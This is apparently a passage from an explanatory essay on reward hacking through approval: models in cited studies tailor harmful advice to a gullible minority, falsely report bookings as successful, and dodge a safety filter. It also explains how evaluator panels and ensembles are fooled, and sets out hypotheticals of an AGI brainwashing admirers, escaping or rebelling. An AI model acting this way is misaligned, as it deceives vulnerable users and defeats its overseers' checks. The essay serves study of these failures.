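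A simple example shows why being rare did not protect the susceptible users. Suppose 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to bad advice, and the other 98 only to good advice.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98 |
| Gives everyone bad advice | 2 |
| Gives bad advice only to the 2 who reward it | 100 |

If the model can tell the two groups apart, approval from the 98 does nothing to discourage bad advice to the other 2.

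When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the text almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the user's situation made that hard to argue. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

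### What tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a standard test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had developed. Even models trained on users who all rewarded harm often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no differently. Standard tests rarely include the cues that mark a susceptible user, so they mostly measure how the model treats the other 98%.

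The researchers then tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' test scores, which made them look safer than they were.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

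A judge of this kind can also help detect the problem after training, but only if someone shows it the right conversations. Only the company that trained the model is likely to have them, because an outside tester doesn't know which users the model learned to treat differently.

The same behaviour emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They had spent less time tuning the training for these models, so they regard the results as a minimum.

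The main weakness of the study is that every user was simulated. The researchers' prompts determined which users would reward bad advice, and the researchers accept that the setup was unrealistic in places. For instance, in the task about advice on actions, users who did something harmful then had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more generously. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. They did not test real people because of cost and ethical problems.

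Real users would also be harder to tell apart. In the count above, targeting is worthwhile only if more than half of the users the model singles out reward bad advice. If 2% of all users do so, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. A background description written to set these users apart might contain a cue that strong, but a few ambiguous remarks in a real conversation might not.

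A simulation cannot establish how strongly manipulation would affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The paper also reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results on whether tailoring a message to the individual makes it much more persuasive.

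### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on real users' approval, using the heart emojis that people could add to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then released three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen groups of users.

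Giving hearts a small weight in training increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell in the company's internal tests. Heavy training on hearts could make it end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. These results confirm that training for real users' approval can lower quality, but an average rise in hearts cannot show whether the chatbot treated some users worse than others.

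OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

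The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company has also seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that they do so broadly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

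Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' opinion more weight than the testers', and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so relying on it to decide whether the model was ready was likely to repeat the weaknesses of the training.

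OpenAI's account supports the general worry about training on thumbs-up ratings, but several things changed at once, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. It is also not evidence of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The company noticed the flattery within days, whereas a model that behaved badly with only one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

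### Hiding the judge's identity

Williams and colleagues think that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that are common enough to raise its average score. If 2 users in 100 reward bad advice and the model can't identify them, good advice gets 98 thumbs-up and bad advice gets 2, so training favours good advice. The protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

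People rating answers to their own questions may also be less impartial. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote the question is especially likely to share it. They conjecture that ratings from people who asked the questions produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters.

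The comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives this conjecture mixed support. When the user had made a false moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Paid workers acting as the user in Anthropic's dataset favoured it by only 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The datasets also differ in their questions and the models that answered them, so the conjecture still needs a direct test.

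Hiding the judge's identity could therefore reduce tailoring. During training, a company could remove profiles and past conversations from the model's input, or have somebody other than the user rate the answer. It could also leave out the stored profile when the chatbot is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction.

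This would not help against weaknesses that everybody shares. None of the users in the booking task could see that the tool had failed, so lying about it worked on all of them. A model can also learn a lot about a user without being given a profile. In the study by Jain and colleagues, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, although it had seen only two weeks of their ordinary questions. Sometimes a model adapts to a single sentence. Sharma and colleagues found that a model's accuracy could fall by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

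Hiding a user's identity can also make answers worse, because some personal information is useful. A vegetarian asking for recipes reasonably expects the chatbot to remember their diet. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that require stored memories, so that a model could not do well across their whole benchmark by ignoring what it knew about the user. GPT-5.2 had the fewest sycophantic failures, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. The two abilities were only weakly correlated across models, so it may be possible to improve one without giving up much of the other.

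The formula for approval helps separate legitimate personalisation from tailoring. Some facts about a user change *q*, the quality of an answer for that person. A steak recipe, for example, is a worse answer for a vegetarian. Other facts change only *m*, how well the answer matches what the user already thinks. A user's politics shouldn't change what a chatbot tells them about last year's crime rate, but may be relevant if they ask which candidate shares their priorities. Because the same fact can be useful for one question and harmful for another, deleting it is a crude solution.

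The therapy task is particularly awkward because hiding signs of dependence on the chatbot would prevent both a bad use of them and a good one. The model used these signs to find people it could safely encourage, but a good adviser would notice them and take more care.

Developers can check for tailoring without hiding anything by asking the same question with different profiles attached. If the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, a change in the substance of the reply may be a sign of tailoring. This works only if the testers include the traits that matter, which the standard tests failed to do.

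Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the user's identity visible and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred agreement, that penalty would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41 units of reward, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the rate of agreement at 20%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and training may teach the model to endorse false beliefs too subtly to be detected.

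### Adapting to an audience and choosing one

None of these models chose its audience, since the user opened the conversation and the company decided whose ratings would count. A model that encourages a user's plans or agrees with their politics is adapting to a judge it was given, and one that lies about a booking is deceiving the user about the quality of its work. The task of advising users on what to do comes closest to audience selection, because there the model could make its judges easier to please by steering them towards something that put them in a better mood.

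An AI system would need more control to choose its raters than to tailor its answers to them. With that control, it might pass demanding users on to another system or ask for a rating only when a conversation had gone well. Assigning raters at random would prevent this selection, but the system could still tailor its answers to each rater. Hiding raters' identities makes tailoring harder but would not stop a system from dropping those who gave it bad scores.

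A model's audience can also change without anyone selecting it. If people who dislike flattery stop using a chatbot, those who enjoy it will give a larger share of the ratings used in the next round of training, just as the commentator's enthusiasts supplied more of the applause after the moderates left. Williams and colleagues' simulated users could not leave, so their experiment cannot show how much more flattering a model would become after repeated training on a shrinking audience.

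## Exploiting the weakest evaluator and changing who evaluates

An AI system that cannot choose its judges may still benefit from the most careless one, depending on how its developer combines their verdicts. Suppose an evaluator pool, meaning the set of human or AI judges who might score a piece of work, has five members. Four wrongly approve bad work 2% of the time, and the fifth 30% of the time. All five approve good work 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

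| Who decides | Chance that bad work passes | Chance that good work passes |
|---|---|---|
| A random judge | 7.6% | 95% |
| The judge the agent prefers | 30% | 95% |
| Any judge who approves | 35% | almost 100% |
| A majority of the five | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| All five together | 0.000005% | 77% |

Suppose four judges each approve bad work 2% of the time and a fifth, careless judge approves it 30% of the time. A randomly chosen judge then approves bad work 7.6% of the time, the average of the five rates. An agent that picks the careless judge makes approval about four times as likely. If one approval is enough and the judges err independently, submitting to all five gets bad work approved about 35% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.7). That is slightly better for the agent than using the careless judge alone, and the agent doesn't need to know which judge is careless.

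Under majority vote, the careless judge needs at least two of the four strict judges to pass bad work. The chance that exactly two strict judges make a mistake is 6 × 0.02² × 0.98², or 0.23%, and the careless judge joins them 30% of the time, so the chance that all three pass bad work is 0.07%. Requiring unanimity cuts the chance of passing bad work to about one in 20 million, but it also rejects 23% of good work, because all five judges approve good work 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time.

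An agent can weaken these protections by trying repeatedly. If it submits a thousand different bad drafts to the majority vote, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

Shared blind spots do more damage. Suppose that 1% of bad work has a fault that none of the five judges can see, while each judge's overall error rate stays the same. Majority vote then passes 1.02% of bad work, 14 times as much as before, and unanimity passes 1%, about 200,000 times as much. These figures assume the agent's bad work is typical. If the agent learns which fault the judges all miss and produces only work with that fault, all of it passes under every rule in the table.

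### Combining reward models

When a company trains a chatbot with a reward model, the chatbot may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stops improving and then falls, a problem researchers call overoptimization. One defence is to use a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among them.

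In this invented example, one of five reward models badly overrates a poor answer. The penalty is half the variance of the five scores, a measure of how far they spread around their mean.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 15 | 5.4 | 3 | −6.1 |

The mean favours the poor answer, because one faulty model can outweigh four sound ones. The other two rules favour the good answer.

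Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from a single formula,

−*β* ln(average of e^(−*r*/*β*)),

where *r* is each model's score and *β* sets how cautious the rule is. A very large *β* gives the mean, and a *β* close to zero gives the minimum. The penalty rule is an approximation that works when the models nearly agree. In the example, the matching value of *β* is 1, and the full formula gives the poor answer 3.2. The approximation gives it −6.1, far below what any of the five models thought it was worth. A penalty for disagreement can therefore be much harsher than its designer intended, including when the dissenting model is the one that is right.

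In an early test of these rules, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement so that they would know the true quality of every answer. They then trained five much smaller models to imitate it. In some tests they made 25% of the training labels wrong, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest.

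With the minimum or the penalty, the true quality of the chosen answers never fell. With the mean, it fell only when some labels were wrong. Coste and colleagues also used the ensembles to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization there, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for differing from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

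All five of their reward models were built from the same pretrained language model, so they may have shared weaknesses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each into several reward models. Ensembles with members from different pretraining runs did best. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries these ensembles chose beat those of the original system 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

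But the chatbots still exploited errors that every reward model in an ensemble shared. In one task, about 8% of the answers that human raters had seen were lists, compared with about half of the chatbot's answers after training. In another, summaries became twice as long. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because even the lowest score is too high when every model overrates the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a chatbot towards answers unlike any that the raters saw, which all the reward models score incorrectly in the same way.

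Developers still use disagreement as a warning sign. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that lowers the reward wherever the members of an ensemble disagree or human raters gave very different scores.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this approach has a limit. Suppose five judges all give an essay 8. The essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5, with all five judges overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which is true, and someone has to check the essay in another way.

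If a developer checks the judges against a single stronger one, random errors in the stronger judge's scores look exactly like an error that all the others share. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two checks that work differently, such as an automatic test of correctness and a separate judge.

They also calculate how much worse searching can make the problem. When an agent produces *K* candidates and submits the one that the ensemble scores highest, their upper limit on how far the score overstates that candidate's quality grows in proportion to √(ln *K*), apart from any fixed bias. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies this part of the limit by √3, or about 1.7. Adding judges averages out their individual errors but does not reduce the error they share.

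### Panels of AI judges

Many developers now use a language model to grade answers, sometimes against a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much like the formula for approval used here. When the score serves as a training reward, the model in training can raise it by appealing to the judge's bias. A developer might hope that a panel of models from different companies would be much harder to fool than any one of them.

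How much a panel adds depends on how often its members are wrong about the same things. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent judges. If *ρ* is 0, ten judges count as ten. If *ρ* is 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates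 would have been right about 94% of the time, but the actual panel was right 72% of the time.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. On those questions, the models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected.

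*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with exam-style questions with set answers. When several of its 15 models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

| Task | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
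|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (main dataset) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because the researchers identified it after seeing the results. A developer who has to pick one judge in advance might pick a worse one, and using a panel avoids relying entirely on a bad choice.

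Better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among newer judges. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two kinds of instructions, and these ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

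Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made the errors more varied, but improved the verdicts only when the added models were good enough. On one dataset, a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models were right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the strong models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the strong models 68.0%.

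Hossain and colleagues also found that no fixed voting rule was always best. If most judges share an error, it helps to give less weight to agreement among judges who tend to be wrong together. If only a few share it, it helps to count the votes from outside that group. They suggest using a small set of examples with known answers to choose the rule. On eight collections of factual claims, their method selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

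A judge of a different design may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly compared language models with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities. On Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

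These studies measured panels on fixed sets of answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judge models to train two small language models on factual questions and looked at what the two learned. Each answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5.

In one case, the judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. It could still answer most of them, getting 94% right when Yue and Vance stopped it from saying that it didn't know. Using a majority vote of five judges helped little because the judges had the same doubts. One model still declined 85% of these questions and the other 95%.

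A judge's isolated mistakes did much less harm. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model learned to repeat it for that question, but this hardly affected its answers to new questions. Models seem to learn the regular patterns in a judge's errors, such as a bias against a topic or a preference for a certain form of answer. A developer who checks only a judge's average accuracy could therefore miss the errors that matter most. These models also adapted to judges they could not choose.

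### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another way to limit the power of a lenient group is to require approval from people outside it. Suppose 80 raters on the left and 20 on the right are judging two notes that correct a misleading post. Note A is approved by 95% of the left and 20% of the right, and Note B by 65% of the left and 60% of the right. Overall, 80% of the raters approve of A and 64% of B, so A would win an ordinary vote. If each note's score is instead the lower of its two approval rates, B wins by 60% to 20%. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this as perhaps the simplest form of bridging, a family of ranking methods that reward agreement across divides.

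Under this rule, a note's writer gains nothing by recruiting more admirers from one side. A hundred more left-wing raters like the first 80 would raise A's overall approval but leave its score at 20%.

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a more elaborate version. Users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. Nobody has to declare a political side, because the system works out each rater's position from past ratings. In simplified form, it models each rating as

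rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's position).

Positions are negative on one side of the main divide and positive on the other, so the last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. A note appears publicly only if its general appeal is high enough. The three terms correspond roughly to leniency, quality and tailoring in the formula for approval. The system tries to isolate the part of the approval that doesn't depend on who gave it by removing the effects of lenient raters and political agreement.

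That remaining part is only an estimate of quality, since people on both sides can like a note that is wrong. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research suggesting that the notes users rate as helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But many accurate notes never appear because they don't win enough agreement. The same paper cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that this had happened to 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation.

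The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) help explain why. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When the simulations copied the patchy way real users rate, the algorithm held back more than 40% under every condition tested. The simulations also showed that biased or coordinated raters can distort the results.

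The rule also needs both sides to take part. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language community may never have enough raters from each side, so its good notes stay hidden. The system also measures disagreement along a single line, so it can place two people who differ about something else at the same point, and their agreement then does not count as a bridge.

X replaced an ordinary majority rule with bridging in March 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared raters' behaviour before and after the change and report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that it reduced polarization. A banner told raters about the new rule, so some may have changed their ratings because they knew that one-sided support would no longer be enough. That would still be a benefit of the rule, but it might not appear in a system that kept its rule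 secret.

Bridging is much like unanimity in the five-judge example. It makes it hard for bad work to pass by pleasing one lenient group, but it rejects a lot of good work as a result. It is most useful where approving bad work does more harm than rejecting good work.

### When critics leave

All these rules assume that the judges stay. Suppose 60 fans rate a service 8 out of 10 and 40 critics rate it 3, for an average of 6.0. If 30 of the critics quit, the average rises to 510/70, or about 7.3, although nobody likes the service any better.

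The average can even rise while the service gets worse. If everyone who remains lowers their rating by half a point, the 60 fans give 7.5 and the 10 remaining critics give 2.5, for an average of 6.8. A company that tracks only this number would think the service had improved.

Whenever someone who rates the service below average leaves, the average rises but the total falls. In this case the total falls from 600 to 510 before anyone lowers their rating, so a company that tried to maximise total approval would have some reason to keep its critics.

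*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how ordinary machine learning can unintentionally drive users away. A company trains a model to minimize average error across its current users. Users it serves badly are more likely to leave, so they supply less of the data for the next round of training, and the next model serves them even worse.

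This can happen to groups that start out equal. Suppose half the users want a setting of −1 and half want 1. If the company minimises the average squared error, it chooses 0, which suits both halves equally. If slightly more people from the −1 group stay by chance, the setting that minimises the error moves towards −1, more of the other group leave, and the setting moves again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, under one simple assumption about how errors make people leave, any small imbalance of this kind leads to unequal groups. In a simulation of a similar problem, two equally large groups began with high accuracy, and after 500 rounds one of them had almost disappeared from the data.

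Their remedy is to train the model to reduce its largest errors. The method ignores users whose error is below a certain threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it, so the company doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to. In the simulation, this kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%. But false or malicious data can look just like data from a neglected minority, and the method would give it extra weight too.

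Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people using autocomplete. They trained ten systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, half with the usual method and half with theirs. A thousand online workers each copied out ten tweets using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how many users would stay over time. Their method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, while the majority fared slightly worse.

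Nobody in this experiment left a service, and the researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it. The experiment still provides evidence that people's willingness to stay depends on how well a system suits them, which the process requires. The shift in users is a side effect in every case, because training rewards the model only for its accuracy on current users.

### When a system learns to change its users

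A system can also learn to change its audience because doing so raises its later scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a service that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Driving away unpredictable users would make the remaining audience easier to predict, much as losing critics raises an average rating.

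A system may not respond to the incentive even when it exists. A learner that considers only its current score has no reason to change its future users. Krueger and colleagues used a game to test whether such learners ignore the future. In each round, an agent can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward in that round by half a point but raises its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that considers only the current round should therefore always defect.

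Simple learners rarely cooperated with their future selves. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training, in which they ran many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate made their next round easier, so they scored higher and the outer loop copied them.

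This can also happen without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five such runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that its previous cooperation had already made more rewarding, and it attributed the extra reward to the current action rather than the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated the news service. Users came back more often if the top article interested them, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. With or without the outer loop, the service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that a system learned to cause it.

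With the outer loop, prediction improved faster, the mix of users shifted faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The greater influence of more accurate systems was not the only reason. Among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, those with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Among less accurate systems, those with the outer loop caused less change, so only fairly capable systems seem to have found this way of raising their scores.

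The extra change is best described as a learned strategy, and the game gives clearer evidence of this because the researchers controlled the exact losses and gains from cooperation. "Strategy" here means only that training selected behaviour for its effect on the future audience. The results give no evidence that the systems planned to get rid of anyone. Krueger and colleagues also did not test a real service. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, by contrast, adapted to a gullible minority without changing who its users were.

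To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that the benefit of a learner's changes went to another learner. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well for the simulated news service.

A company can create an outer loop by accident. Suppose it tries two versions of a chatbot on 100 users each for a month and keeps the one with the higher average rating. One version retains all its users and scores 6.0. The other loses 30 critics and scores 7.3 among the 70 who remain, so the company bases the next version on it. This process favours versions that drive critics away, even if neither chatbot has any information about its audience. If the company instead averages the last rating from everyone who started the month, both versions score 6.0.

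## Whether a brain-like AGI would choose its own admirers

The systems that Krueger and colleagues trained had no drive for approval. They changed their users only because training happened to favour doing so. A future AI might have something closer to a human approval drive, because some researchers are considering building one in.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a research group has built a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by reinforcement as he thinks people do. The AGI is powerful and callous, and other groups will probably build their own within a year or two. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* explains that such an AI would have no approval drive unless the programmers added one, and that nobody yet knows how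 to do that.

He considers adding one because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward, his version of that drive, could give it pride, respect for people's preferences and a wish to follow norms. But the same drive might lead it to look for people who are easy to please. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

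1. The drive rewards perceived approval, whether or not the AI deserves it.
2. Some approvers are more lenient than others.
3. The AI can affect who approves of it, or whose approval counts.
4. Doing this is cheaper than behaving better.
5. Nothing in the drive makes approval won this way count for less.

If all five are true, an AI that tries to get as much approval as it can will practise audience selection. Byrnes discusses most of these points but does not combine them into one argument, so this is a reconstruction.

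### Perceived approval and merit

Byrnes's proposed circuit responds to how another person seems to feel, which supports the premise about perceived approval. But people often behave well when nobody can see them, so the human drive seems to depend on more than appearances.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and would deceive its owner when that worked better. Unlike the button, which depends on what the owner sees, Approval Reward depends on a person's own thoughts. Someone who plans to cheat knows that it is cheating, so the admirer they imagine watching knows it too.

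This makes the drive harder to fool, but it doesn't tie the reward to merit. The imagined admirer objects only to what the AI believes the real one would object to. If the AI admires people who enjoy flattery, it can flatter them without imagining that they object.

### Control over the audience

People differ in leniency, so a developer might give the AI only one approver. But that person may be more lenient on some days than on others. If their leniency has the same standard deviation across days as leniency has across people, an AI that can recognise their moods and show its work on the best of ten days will gain as much, on average, as it would by picking the most lenient of ten people. The developer would therefore also have to fix when the AI shows its work.

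Byrnes's favourite plan would give the AI little choice of audience. The AI would have read-only access to books and websites, and would discuss with people how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. But he accepts that it might escape. It might also be superhumanly persuasive, in which case it could change the people it talked to even if it couldn't choose them.

The AI could also change whose approval counts without doing anything visible. If it learned the way Byrnes thinks people do, it would have the same motive to stop paying attention to its critics.

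He suggests fixing the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend" so that the AI never feels spite. This would also prevent the AI from escaping a critic's disapproval by coming to see the critic as an enemy, though he doesn't mention that effect. The AI could still ignore the critic or decide that the critic was unimportant.

Byrnes is unsure whether the change would work, because the circuit relies on briefly simulating other people's feelings, and leaving out a major emotion might disrupt that. A commenter on *Notes* argues that whatever leads an AI to make friends will probably lead it to make enemies too, and that a more capable system would resist attempts to separate the two.

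### The price of admiration

Byrnes presents his main worry as an imagined debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could feel far more adulation than any human can now. This is the extreme form of cultivating a judge, with no obvious limit on how lenient the judge can become.

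A very able AI might not need such methods, because good work would be easy for it. In the earlier model, work of quality *e* took an employee *e*²/2 units of effort, and the employee did better with a soft judge (*b* = 3, *s* = 0.2) than with a strict one (*b* = 0, *s* = 1). Suppose the AI needs only a tenth as much effort, or *e*²/20. The table shows approval minus effort.

| | Strict judge | Soft judge |
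|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0.5 | 3.02 |
| AI that works at a tenth of the cost | 5 | 3.2 |
| The same AI, if judges cannot recognise quality above 3 | 2.55 | 3.2 |

The AI prefers the strict judge as long as that judge can recognise its best work, like the top student at Cornell, who loses nothing by taking a strict course. But once the AI's work is better than people can recognise, further improvement earns no more approval, and the AI prefers the lenient judge again. It would prefer a brainwashed fan with a leniency of 10 to every judge in the table.

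Byrnes expects people to have trouble judging the work that matters most. He thinks that if they asked an AI how to make superintelligence safe, and it wanted them to be pleased with the answer, it would give them a convincing plan that might be wrong. Experts disagree about such plans, so some of them must already find wrong plans convincing.

He also thinks an AI that wants approval immediately will become sycophantic, while one that wants it eventually will resort to brainwashing. This suggests that a patient AI would have more reason to change its audience than an impatient one, which would tailor its answers to the audience it had.

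Changing the audience could be dangerous for the AI, since people might notice and shut it down. A commenter on *Notes* argued that developers could train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they would prefer a modest but reliable reward to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example in which people ask such an AI how to stop somebody else's rogue AI. It has three options:

- It can rebel, with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of losing everything.
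- It can give appealing advice that won't work, and collect its payment before the disaster.
- It can give honest advice, which earns a payment and prevents the disaster if people accept it, but otherwise leaves the AI with nothing.

If people would accept honest advice no more than half the time, honesty is worse for the AI than rebellion, because it offers a smaller reward with no better chance of getting it. This is still true if the AI is more risk-averse. Greater risk aversion can also make giving appealing advice more attractive, since the reward for it is certain.

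The commenter answered that people could let the AI act on its own judgement, so it would not have to persuade them. Byrnes thought that an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted. Their exchange was about AIs that want resources, but the same reasoning seems to apply to AIs that want approval. Risk aversion might stop an AI from brainwashing its audience but give it more reason to flatter them.

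### Pride as a discount on easy praise

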